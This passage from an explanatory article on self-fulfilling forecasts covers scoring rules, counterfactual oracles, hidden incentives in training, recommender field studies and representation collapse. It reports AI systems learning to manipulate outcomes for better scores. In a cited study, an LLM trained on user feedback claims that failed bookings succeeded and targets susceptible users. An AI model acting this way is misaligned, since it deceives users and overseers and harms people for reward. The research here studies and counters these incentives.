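*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*) × *G*′(*p*)/*G*″(*p*).

*G*′ measures how much the forecaster gains by moving the outcome, and *G*″ measures how strongly the rule penalizes misreporting. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential rule, in which *G*(*p*) grows like e^(*Kp*). The ratio *G*′/*G*″ is then 1/*K* everywhere, so the designer can make the error as small as they like by choosing a large enough *K*.

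This scoring rule makes the stakes very uneven. If the slope can be as high as 0.5, keeping the error below one percentage point requires *K* = 50. A small misreport then lowers the expected score about 4,000 times as much near a probability of two thirds as it does near one half. A human expert might earn millions for accuracy on one question and cents on another, and an AI system trained this way might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule that limits the error as tightly has a version of this problem.

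The exponential rule also favours some honest forecasts over others. It gives the highest score when the event is likely, so in the bank example it would lead the forecaster to a forecast close to 90%. The designer can reverse the rule to favour the lowest honest probability, but has to know in advance which outcome is better.

In a model that includes audits, a simple class of scoring rules removes the incentive to manipulate yes-or-no outcomes (Chan, 2022, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*).

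With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every *f* with a given amount of influence. Many different forecasts then have the same honest score. Shifting the report from one of these forecasts to another does little by itself to lower the forecaster's score, and depending on *f*, the shift may move the real probabilities towards a higher score. When influence is small, the unavoidable error in the proof is only about 1.3% of the influence, but this is a lower bound on the worst-case error, which could be higher.

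Boeken and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring only the forecast's own error and leaving out the outcome's uncertainty. This requires several outcomes under the same forecast. If an event happens in a fraction *p̂* of *n* cases, the evaluator computes

(*p̂* − *p*)² − *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/(*n* − 1),

where the subtraction corrects for chance variation in *p̂*. The expected value is zero for an honest forecast and positive for any other, so the forecaster gains nothing by making outcomes more predictable. The method needs at least two outcomes, and many more for a reliable estimate, which suits a hospital with thousands of similar patients but not a newspaper with one troubled bank. It also scores all three honest bank forecasts equally, so it gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the safe one.

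A forecaster can also reach a fixed point by repeatedly changing its forecast to match the results of the previous one, without considering how the new forecast will change those results. In the bank example, this process ends at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above. The final forecast is honest, but if the initial forecast is near 60%, a difference of a few percentage points can determine whether the bank is likely to survive.

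Demski described a similar process in a comment on John Maxwell (2019), *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*. If a person often does what the system predicts, their behavior becomes slightly more regular. The system learns the new pattern, and the behavior becomes more regular still, without the person or the system having to look for a fixed point. Depending on the method, ordinary training may lead to such forecasts or to the more extreme ones that score best.

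### Forecasts as advice

Many forecasts affect outcomes because people use them to make decisions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without this care and a 20% risk with it.

No forecast of these patients' risk of death can match the risk that results from it. If the system forecasts 90%, they get the extra care and their risk falls to 20%, but if it forecasts 20%, they don't get the care and their risk is 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the highest that does not trigger the care, and it leaves nine in ten of these patients to die. Its expected squared error is 0.13, compared with more than 0.41 for any forecast that triggers the care.

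The hospital could ask for two forecasts, one for each decision. These are called conditional forecasts, and they make an honest answer possible again, provided that the forecasts affect the patient only through the decision. But the hospital can check only the forecast for the decision it takes, which creates a different incentive.

| Forecast risk without extra care | Forecast risk with extra care | Hospital's decision | Actual risk | Expected squared error |
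|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (true) | 20% (true) | Extra care | 20% | 0.16 |
| 90% (true) | 95% (false) | No extra care | 90% | 0.09 |

The false forecast keeps the hospital from giving the care, so nobody finds out that it was false. The other forecast is accurate, and the system earns a better score because deaths are easier to predict at a rate of 90% than at 20%. Boeken and colleagues give a milder example, in which a traffic forecaster predicts a severe jam on a road where traffic is hard to predict. Drivers take another road, and the score depends only on the forecast for the road they take.

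Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can fully solve this problem for a single adviser if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. Boeken and colleagues proved a related result for decisions that can depend on the forecast in other ways.

There are exceptions, but they have serious drawbacks. The decision-maker could reward the adviser according to how good the result is, which removes the conflict of interest but requires putting a value on every outcome. Or they could sometimes choose at random, so that any of the adviser's forecasts might be tested. This works if every action has some chance of being chosen and the score gives more weight to rarely chosen ones. The hospital would then have to withhold useful care from some patients to give its adviser a reason to forecast honestly.

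### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution is to ask at least two forecasters and score each one relative to the others. Each forecaster receives its score under an ordinary proper scoring rule minus the average score of its rivals, with every forecast scored on the action the decision-maker takes. These relative scores add up to zero. If the outcome becomes easier to predict, everyone's ordinary score rises by the same amount, so the difference between them depends only on their errors.

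The decision-maker also needs a rule for handling conflicting forecasts. In Hudson's main version, they judge each action by the most favourable forecast anyone has given for it, then take the action that looks best.

In the hospital example, suppose both forecasters falsely report a 95% risk with extra care. The hospital withholds the care, and both score zero. Either could do better by telling the truth. If one reports the true risk of 20%, the hospital gives the care, and that forecaster's expected squared error is 0.16, compared with 0.72 for the other. A forecaster who falsely claims that the risk without the care is only 5% can also persuade the hospital to withhold it, but will then lose heavily to an honest rival.

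Hudson proved that, under this kind of zero-sum scoring, the decision-maker takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest in every equilibrium, that is, whenever no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. Hudson also proved that no other rule that treats outcomes, actions and forecasters alike can guarantee this, so an ordinary accuracy contest would not.

The guarantee has several conditions.

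- Every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Without this, a forecaster who knows more than its rivals about one action can gain by steering the decision towards it.
- The forecasters don't collude. Hudson's definition of equilibrium considers only changes by one forecaster at a time.
- The list of actions is detailed enough. A diner who asks only which restaurant to visit leaves the forecasters free to influence what they order.
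- The decision-maker needs honest forecasts only for the action taken. Forecasters have no reason to lie about other actions, but usually no strong reason to be accurate either. Choosing at random among several acceptable actions gives them one, without ever requiring a terrible choice.

A detailed list of actions could be enormous, but Hudson shows that the decision-maker can search it by repeatedly halving it, so a million actions would take about 20 comparisons.

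Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences used the forecasts to choose actions, usually taking the one that looked best. Training deliberately let the forecasting model learn from its effect on that choice. In one zero-sum version, the model competed against a copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In another, it competed against the same network with some units randomly switched off, which made the forecasts slightly different.

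Without zero-sum scoring, the model became the most accurate on the actions the decision-maker took, so an auditor who checked only those actions would have ranked this manipulative model first. But the model's accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Under both zero-sum versions, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

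Zero-sum scoring also reduced manipulation in a model that had already learned it. Training the model against a slightly different forecast removed the behaviour faster and more fully than removing the incentive did. Training it against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the incentive, which makes sense because the two produce nearly the same updates.

The results held up when Hudson changed the scoring rule, the way of combining forecasts and the number of forecasters. But the competing forecasts came from the same network, so the experiment hardly tested cases where competing forecasters have very different information. The experiment also built in the incentive to manipulate, so it shows how the remedy performs but not how often the problem arises.

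### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

Joint scoring requires a decision-maker who can list the available actions, and a newspaper can't do that for thousands of depositors. Another approach is to score only forecasts that could not have influenced anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call a system scored this way a counterfactual Oracle. An Oracle is an AI system that can act only by answering questions, and they worried that a very capable one might use its answers to manipulate people into giving it more control.

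Each question goes as follows.

1. The system gives its answer without knowing whether anyone will read it.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure" occurs. Nobody sees the answer. An automated program waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
3. Otherwise, the operators end the episode with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.

The reward is *I* × *S*, where *S* is the prediction score and *I* is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise, so the system gains nothing by manipulating readers. It does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this as a diagram in which the answer's effects on the real world cannot affect the reward.

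Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earns a fixed profit if nobody reads the forecast, and 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast if people read it. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on forecasts that people read.

For a company that would earn 6 if left alone, the trained network forecasts 6. Publishing the forecast raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the published figure is too low. A forecast that accounted for its own influence would be 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Training does not reward the network for finding that figure or for steering profits in any direction.

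The design has other drawbacks. If erasures happen once in 100 questions, the operators need about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 scored answers. When an erasure occurs, they also have to do without the answer, and they mustn't put the same question to a second system. If they did, the first system's score would depend on what happened after people read the second system's answer, and the first system could take that into account.

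The questions must also have answers that a program can check without human help. Asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure, when nobody has seen the forecast. The protection fails if the system can manipulate the program that scores it.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning, so the operators never have to hide a real answer. The forecast's quality then depends on how well that model represents a world in which no one reads the forecast.

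A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is well suited to warnings, since people want to know what will happen if they do nothing. The Ebola projection was a forecast of this kind. Judged against the number of cases that followed, it was badly wrong, and an ordinary prediction score would have penalized it because people heeded it. But a depositor who reads that a bank is safe also needs to know what other readers will do, and this kind of forecast leaves that out.

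## Checking whether training rewards influence over the data

A forecaster that can influence outcomes may score better by being dishonest. For example, it might overstate the danger of a bank run and so help cause one. A system won't necessarily learn this strategy in training, because that depends on the training algorithm as well as the score. A developer who changes only the algorithm may therefore start to reward influence by accident.

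Krueger and colleagues introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learning system's input data that its own behaviour causes. A crash-prediction system causes a beneficial shift of this kind if its warnings help drivers avoid collisions. Snow would also shift the data of a system trained in summer, but the system wouldn't have caused that change. Auto-induced shifts can also be harmful. For example, patients with asthma can have a low predicted risk from pneumonia because doctors have treated them more aggressively. If a hospital relaxed their care because of the prediction, it would make the prediction false and harm the patients.

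### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things that people often run together when they say that a system "has an incentive".

- An incentive is **present** if the behaviour would improve the system's performance.
- It is **revealed** to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is **hidden**.
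- It is **pursued** if the learner actually behaves that way.

The news recommender has an incentive to drive readers away whenever some kinds of reader are easier to predict than others. A training algorithm that scores the recommender only on the current click hides this incentive, because losing a reader affects only later clicks. An algorithm that compares whole recommenders after a month of use may reveal it. Even then, the recommender may not learn to drive readers away, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which stories do so.

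Developers routinely hide incentives from models. For example, a model would score better if it memorized the answers to its final test, so developers keep the test data out of training. Hiding an incentive does not forbid the behaviour, so a recommender with no revealed incentive to change its readers' tastes may still change them by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding a system for keeping tastes fixed, since people also change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument.

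It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an incentive is hidden from a system. If a system does not change its readers, training may not have revealed any incentive to do so, or the system may have trained too briefly to learn how. Krueger and colleagues therefore built "unit tests", problems so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### Paying a little now for an easier target later

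The supervised-learning test has no inputs. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers with mean zero, *y*₁ and *y*₂, and its loss is the squared error. The variance of *y*₂ is always 1, while the variance of *y*₁ is *s*σ², where the hidden state *s* is either 0 or 1. The learner's predictions are *ŷ*₁ and *ŷ*₂. If *ŷ*₂ is above 0.5, *s* is 0 at the next step, and otherwise it is 1.

The intended solution is to predict zero for both. With σ² = 1, the expected squared errors then add up to 1 + 1 = 2 at each step. A learner that keeps *ŷ*₂ just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to its error on *y*₂ but removes all the variance of *y*₁ at the next step. Its total error settles at about 1.25 per step, which is 0.75 lower than the intended solution's. This strategy lowers the total error whenever σ² is larger than 0.25.

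Ordinary gradient descent passed the test even though the incentive was present. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the loss on the current step. The expected slope of that loss with respect to *ŷ*₂ is 2*ŷ*₂, so on average the updates move *ŷ*₂ towards zero. The slope does not include the effect of *ŷ*₂ on the next step's variance, so gradient descent does not reveal the incentive.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method for tuning learning algorithms. It works as follows.

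1. Many learners train in parallel by gradient descent.
2. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, the program compares their performance. In this test it used the loss on the interval's last step.
3. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including what they have learned.
4. It randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate, and training resumes.

The loss function stayed the same, but large populations now often failed the test. A learner whose *ŷ*₂ happens to be above 0.5 has an easier target, so its loss tends to be lower when the program compares learners, and the program copies it. Larger populations are more likely to contain such a learner, and shorter intervals between comparisons give the program more chances to copy it.

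### An agent that should ignore the future

The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The table shows the reward for each step.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by ½ but lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −½. But the researchers set the training algorithm to count only the current reward, so the agent should defect. They wanted this "myopic" behaviour because an agent that maximizes only its current reward gains nothing from changing its future data.

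Simple policy-gradient training, which makes rewarded actions more likely, produced agents that defected. Adding population-based training with large populations and short intervals often led to cooperation. One reason is that selection can optimize over a longer period than the learner does. When Krueger and colleagues replaced this selection with an outer loop that maximized total reward over the last *T* steps, agents cooperated only if *T* was greater than 1.

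Population-based training failed even when it compared the agents after every step, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it also exploits a correlation between an agent's current and previous actions. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time as well, so it tends to be in the row of the table with higher rewards. Selection on current reward alone can therefore favour cooperators.

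The same correlation can mislead a single learner. Q-learning estimates the average reward of each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If the agent were equally likely to be in either row, it would estimate 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, and so defect. But an agent that repeats itself mostly receives the −½ for defecting twice and the 0 for cooperating twice, which can make the two estimates almost equal. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent mostly cooperated, and the failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. These failures required one invented memory of defection and an initial state of cooperation; otherwise, the agents always learned to defect. Still, they show that an algorithm set to ignore the future may not do so.

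### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up some reward to make the next step easier, the benefit goes to the learner that arrives next. If there are more learners than steps between one selection and the next, no learner returns to the same copy within that interval.

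In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without population-based training. The main exception was the prisoner's dilemma, where populations of 10 with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Q-learning with context swapping passed every run.

It did not work on a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader arrives, the recommender chooses an article type for the top position, and the reader clicks something. Readers become more loyal to the site if the top article interests them, and their interest in that type of article grows either way. The recommender is a small neural network trained by gradient descent to predict clicks. In half the runs, population-based training also selected among 20 recommenders by accuracy every ten steps.

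Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but the readership and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of reader remained. Faster learning might explain some of this, so the researchers also compared recommenders that were equally accurate. Recommenders under selection changed their readers less than the others did when accuracy was below about 60%, but more when it was higher, which suggests that only fairly strong predictors could exploit the incentive.

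The experiment can't show how much real recommenders change their readers, because the researchers programmed the simulated readers to change, using a model they called "extremely crude". It does show that selecting for accuracy can increase the change. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the change. Without selection, swapping mainly made learning harder, probably because the 20 simulated readerships diverged, so a recommender that suited one did not suit the next. Real sites would face the same difficulty if they rotated recommenders between groups of readers.

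### An argument its author withdrew

*Predictors as Agents*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that a powerful enough predictor would steer the world even if its designers trained it only to predict. In its example, a model predicts the view from a camera in an AI laboratory, and researchers there consult the predictions. Bob, one of the people in the example, suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him. If the model predicts that Alice will denounce him, Bob spreads rumours about her and she does denounce him. If it predicts that she will support him, they make up. Both predictions are fixed points, since each is correct once Bob has read it. The post argues that the model will output whichever one is easier to predict in detail.

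The author later added a note at the top saying the argument is wrong. Suppose a generative model, which produces its predictions by sampling, gives fixed point A a probability of 70% and fixed point B 30%. It predicts A 70% of the time, and A happens 70% of the time. The model already matches the data, so training doesn't push it to change the proportions. The model will gradually learn to predict the details of A better, but it won't move towards B just because B is easier to predict.

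Suppose the model loses 3 bits on the details whenever A happens and 1 bit whenever B happens. Its expected log loss is then about 3.3 bits, including 0.9 bits for uncertainty about which of the two will happen. If it always predicted B, and B then always happened, its loss would be only 1 bit, so there is an incentive to switch to B. But ordinary training fits the probabilities to outcomes that have already occurred, and the model's 70% for A and 30% for B fit those perfectly. No small change in those probabilities lowers the loss on that data.

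Even after the retraction, the author expects fixed points that are simpler for the model to learn to get more weight. The proportions may also drift, probably towards A because it is already ahead. The retraction does not cover a developer who trains many such models and keeps the one with the lowest loss. A model that happened to favour B would win that comparison, much as the learners with an easier target did in the unit test.

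### Which training methods lead to honest forecasts

The same distinction applies to forecasts of a single probability. As before, let *f*(*p*) be the probability of the event after the system publishes *p*. The slope of the expected squared error, counting every effect of the forecast, is

2(*p* − *f*(*p*)) − *f*′(*p*)(2*p* − 1).

The first term pushes the forecast towards the probability that results from it. The second rewards the forecaster for making the outcome more certain. Once the outcome *y* (0 or 1) is known, ordinary gradient descent reduces (*p* − *y*)² as if the forecast could not have affected *y*. On average, this gives only the first term, which is zero exactly when the forecast equals the resulting probability. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe this as a "stop-gradient" in front of the outcome.

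Oesterheld and colleagues examined several methods that leave out the second term in this way. Treutlein and Hudson also list methods that reintroduce it.

| Method | Where it tends to lead |
|---|---|
| Retraining repeatedly on the results of the last forecast | An honest forecast |
| Gradient descent on observed outcomes | An honest forecast |
| No-regret learning, judged on the outcomes that occurred | Honest forecasts on average |
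| A prediction market with many small traders | A nearly honest forecast |
| Policy-gradient training or Q-learning, with the forecast as the action | The best-scoring forecast |
| A search for learning algorithms with the best accumulated score | The best-scoring forecast |

**Repeated retraining** converges to the honest forecast of 80% in the earlier example, where changing the forecast moves the event's probability by a fifth as much. Starting from 50%, the forecasts go to 74%, 78.8% and 79.8%. The best-scoring forecast was 90%. Retraining is certain to converge if the event's probability always moves by less than some fixed fraction of the change in the forecast.

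As in the bank example, the starting point determines which of several honest forecasts the system reaches, even if another would score better. Suppose an event can't happen if the forecast is below 40% and has an 80% chance otherwise. Forecasts of 0% and 80% are both honest, and 0% has no error. But a system that starts at 50% ends at 80%, with an expected squared error of 0.16. Oesterheld and colleagues consider letting the starting point determine the forecast safer than choosing the honest forecast with the best score, because the system does not optimize which outcome occurs.

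**No-regret learning** compares a forecaster's total score with that of a rival who sees each published forecast, knows the probability that results from it, and reports that probability. Under a strictly proper score and some technical conditions, the average gap between their scores shrinks to zero if and only if the forecaster's average error does. The forecasts could still keep switching between fixed points. If regret is defined so that each alternative forecast gets the score it would have earned if it had been published and influenced the outcome, low regret leads to the best-scoring forecast instead.

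In a prediction market, one trader's forecast moves the market's forecast only slightly. Suppose a trader has 1% of the weight, and the event's probability moves by half as much as the market's forecast. Under squared error, the trader's best-scoring forecast then differs from the honest one by at most a quarter of a percentage point. This assumes that everyone forecasts once and knows how the market affects the event. A trader with a large share of the money could still gain by distorting the market's forecast.

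Reinforcement learning can favour dishonest forecasts because it treats a forecast as an action. It makes forecasts that scored well more likely, even if they did so by changing the outcome. Two developers using the same proper scoring rule can therefore reward different behaviour if only one of them trains with reinforcement learning.

These results describe what training encourages, and a trained model may behave differently on new questions. Treutlein and Hudson argue that a model trained on historical data may never learn to steer outcomes, since its predictions cannot change the past. Lukas Finnveden made a similar point in the comments on John Maxwell's post about the fictional Predict-O-Matic. He thought that a model trained on data it could not affect, and then frozen, probably would not seek self-fulfilling predictions. But he expected that if predictions affected later training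 data, enough training would select for models that find such predictions. Many deployed systems are trained under these conditions, because their developers keep retraining them on how users respond.

### Evidence from deployed systems

Field experiments have found that recommenders can change what people do and think. None of the experiments below tested whether people became easier to predict, or whether training favoured the changes because they improved a score. The evidence that training can favour manipulation comes from simulated users.

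In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one, chosen at random. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 7.4 points more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president. They also used X more. Their party allegiance and hostility to the other party did not measurably change.

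Switching the algorithm off had no comparable political effect, probably because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it, although the two groups of users may also have differed in ways the researchers could not observe. If people did keep following these accounts, an auditor who only switches a feed off can miss effects it has already had. This may be why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, found no political effects.

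Another field experiment, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), tracked both the recommender and the users of a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. Users in the campaign watched 14.75% more late at night and 2.18% more overall than a randomly chosen control group, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

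Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had rarely shown some users celebrity videos, so it had little chance to learn that those users liked them. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender went on showing these users related videos. The increase in use was measured, and the changes in users' feeds support the explanation. If it is correct, the recommender discovered a taste that users already had, which is closer to learning their preferences than to steering them, even though it defeated the campaign's purpose.

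Developers of chatbots also select models by how users respond. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of Meta's models for social chat. The developers deploy a model, collect conversations, train a successor, and compare the two models on randomly chosen users for a week. Seven of the eight models they tested this way increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of depth. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences. The developers also used predictions of whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but only to select training examples.

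This outer loop is like the one in the unit tests, but it selects for engagement instead of accuracy. It could favour a model that makes people more dependent on it, since their extra messages would count as engagement. That is conjecture, because Nie and colleagues measured how much people used the models, not how the models changed the people using them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when training rewards approval directly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Within a few rounds, it learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded and to encourage harmful habits in users who welcomed the encouragement. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded this, the model learned to recognize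 them from their descriptions and treated the others normally.

Most of this behaviour exploits weaknesses that users already have. One of the simulations comes closer to auto-induced shift, because the model could gain by changing what the user did. In it, the user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then acts and returns to the conversation. Users who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings, and the model learned to get more users to try it by leaving out the risks. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, and none of their experiments measured an effect on real people. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so anyone relying on those tests to look for such effects may miss them.

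## Checking whether the system sets its own prediction targets

A recommender has to change its readers to make their clicks easier to predict, but some systems produce their own targets and can change them directly. An image model may be trained to predict its own internal representation of a hidden part of a picture, and a language model may be rewarded for giving the answer it gives most often. A forecaster that can choose its questions also has some control over how hard its targets are to predict.

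### Predicting codes instead of pixels

Joint-embedding prediction is a way to train an image model without labels. The training code hides part of an image. An encoder *f* turns the visible part, *x*, into a code, which is a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. A target encoder *f*′ does the same for the hidden part, *y*. A predictor *g* then tries to guess the hidden part's code from the visible part's code. The usual loss is the squared error

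‖*g*(*f*(*x*)) − *f*′(*y*)‖².

A model that had to predict pixels would spend much of its effort on details such as the exact position of each leaf. Here the encoders can leave such details out. Unfortunately, they can also leave out everything else. If both encoders give every image the same code *c*, and the predictor always outputs *c*, then

loss = ‖*c* − *c*‖² = 0, and

information about the image in its code = I(*x*; *c*) = 0.

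In representation collapse, the system removes all the variance from its target, so it can predict perfectly without encoding any information about the image.

### Is collapse an optimal solution?

A common precaution is to stop the gradient at the target. Training then moves the prediction towards the target code, not the reverse. Treutlein and Hudson described the same stop-gradient for forecasts.

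Hong (2026), in *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning*, proved that a constant code is still a global minimum when the gradient is stopped. Hong's loss is the negative cosine similarity between the predicted and actual codes, which can't go below −1, and a constant code achieves −1 on every image. Stopping the gradient changes how training adjusts a network, but it doesn't change the loss of any given network. The same reasoning applies to squared error.

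Hong also trained small networks to predict the code of the next patch of an image, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The table shows how accurately a simple classifier identified the digit or object from the network's internal states. It also shows the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the patch codes vary.

| Data and training | Loss (−1 is perfect) | Effective rank | Classifier accuracy |
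|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, gradient stopped | −0.926 | 17.1 | 87.3% |
| Digits, gradient not stopped | −1.000 | 4.0 | 60.0% |
| Digits, predicting the current patch | −1.000 | 14.6 | 50.1% |
| Photographs, gradient stopped | −0.958 | 21.0 | 32.2% |
| Photographs, gradient not stopped | −1.000 | 2.1 | 32.7% |

On the digits, the networks with a perfect loss had the worst internal states. One of them had to predict the same patch it received as input, so it could copy the code. Its codes stayed varied, so a check for collapse would have missed the problem. The photographs are a weaker test. A classifier on raw pixels scored 32.1%, so the networks in these short, single-seed runs had not learned much that a collapse could destroy.

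Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, studied a version of joint-embedding prediction in which the predictor gives a probability distribution over target codes. Huang proved that if the target encoder gives different codes to at least some inputs, no globally optimal solution has an encoder that gives every visible part the same code. This doesn't contradict Hong, who allows the target codes to collapse too.

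A small example shows why this assumption matters. Suppose the target code is +1 for half the images and −1 for the other half. An encoder that ignores its input can do no better than predict 0, which gives a squared error of 1, while an informative encoder can reduce the error to 0. But if the target encoder outputs 0 for every image, the encoder that ignores its input also has an error of 0.

Huang's theorem therefore rules out collapse when the targets come from a fixed, informative encoder. In most designs, however, the target encoder gradually copies the other encoder, so if the other encoder collapses, the targets eventually collapse too. VJEPA's loss includes a penalty that keeps each target's distribution close to a standard bell curve. This stops the codes from shrinking to a point, but it can't ensure that the targets differ, because the penalty is zero when every input gets that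 same standard curve.

### Why training often avoids collapse

Training starts from random weights and takes small steps, so it may never reach the collapsed solution. *Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) works out when training moves away from collapse, for linear networks close to the point where every code is zero.

Their argument is easiest to follow with single numbers. Let the encoder multiply its input by *w*, the target encoder by *a*, and the predictor by *p*. Let *s* be the variance of the visible input and *c* its covariance with the full input. Gradient descent then changes *w* at the rate

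*pca* − *p*²*sw*.

The first term, the drive, pulls the code towards the target, and the second, the decay, shrinks it. When *a* is close to *w*, the code grows if the ratio *c*/(*ps*) is above 1 and otherwise shrinks towards zero. With *s* = 1 and *c* = 0.8, a predictor that starts at 0.5 gives a ratio of 1.6 and the code avoids collapse, while one that starts at 2 gives a ratio of 0.4 and the code collapses. A larger network has many directions, each with its own ratio, and the number of ratios above 1 limits how many directions the codes can grow in.

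De Melo Costa and colleagues tested this on more than 800 versions of a simple model for tabular data. The table shows averages for the versions that received most of their input, across three datasets and five seeds. Accuracy is relative to each dataset's range.

| Predictor's starting scale | Final loss | Effective rank | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.098 | 16.3 | 0.87 |
| Medium | 0.069 | 14.3 | 0.79 |
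| High | 0.031 | 5.9 | 0.59 |

A developer who picked the model with the lowest loss would have picked the worst one. The theory is exact only for linear networks near the collapsed point, but it led to a change that helped larger models. In a pilot on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, initializing the predictor to pass its input through almost unchanged raised classification accuracy from 25.2% to 31.7%.

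### Ways to prevent collapse

Most designs stop the gradient and also update the target encoder slowly. After each training step, its weights θ′ move a little towards the other encoder's weights θ:

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ.

With τ = 0.996, a typical value, the target encoder moves 0.4% of the remaining distance to θ at each step, so it would need about 173 steps to get halfway to a fixed θ. In the linear theory of De Melo Costa and colleagues, τ affects how fast the codes grow or shrink but not which of the two happens, so slow updates can delay a collapse without preventing it.

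Another approach penalizes collapsed codes directly. VICReg, which Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and Yann LeCun introduced in 2022, adds two penalties to the prediction loss. In simple form they are

variance penalty = Σⱼ max(0, 1 − *s*ⱼ), and

covariance penalty = Σ *C*ⱼₖ² over all pairs *j* ≠ *k*,

where *s*ⱼ is the standard deviation of the code's *j*th number across a batch of images, and *C*ⱼₖ is the covariance of the *j*th and *k*th numbers. A constant code has no spread, so it pays the full variance penalty of 1 for each number. A code that repeats one useful number a thousand times avoids that penalty but pays a heavy covariance penalty.

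Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, subtract the entropy of the codes, H(*z*), from the log loss, with a weight λ. The decomposition of log loss shows why this works. The expected log loss is the entropy of the code given the past, plus the KL divergence. Subtracting H(*z*) with λ = 1 leaves

KL − I(*z*; past).

Less varied codes no longer improve the score, because they also contain less information that the past can predict. Entropy is hard to estimate for codes made up of many numbers, so Liu and colleagues use a substitute that penalizes the model for giving high probability to codes from unrelated moments.

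*Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Huang, 2026) considers fitting a single Gaussian to the visible and hidden codes together, which should in principle control their spread automatically but can fail to. The fit includes the term *z*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*z*, which is meant to pull matching codes together. If *C* is the covariance of the same batch, this term averages to the number of dimensions whatever the codes are, so it gives no training signal. That leaves only the logarithm of *C*'s determinant, which falls as the codes shrink.

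### Partial collapse

Codes can lose most of their information without becoming constant. To measure this, researchers find the independent directions in which the codes vary and calculate the share *p*ᵢ of the total variation that lies along each one. The effective rank is

exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ).

If the codes vary equally in four directions, the effective rank is 4. If one direction has 97% of the variance and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. Some studies, including those of Hong and of De Melo Costa and colleagues, calculate the shares from standard deviations instead of variances. This would give an effective rank of 2.2 in the second example, so an auditor needs to check the formula before comparing values across studies.

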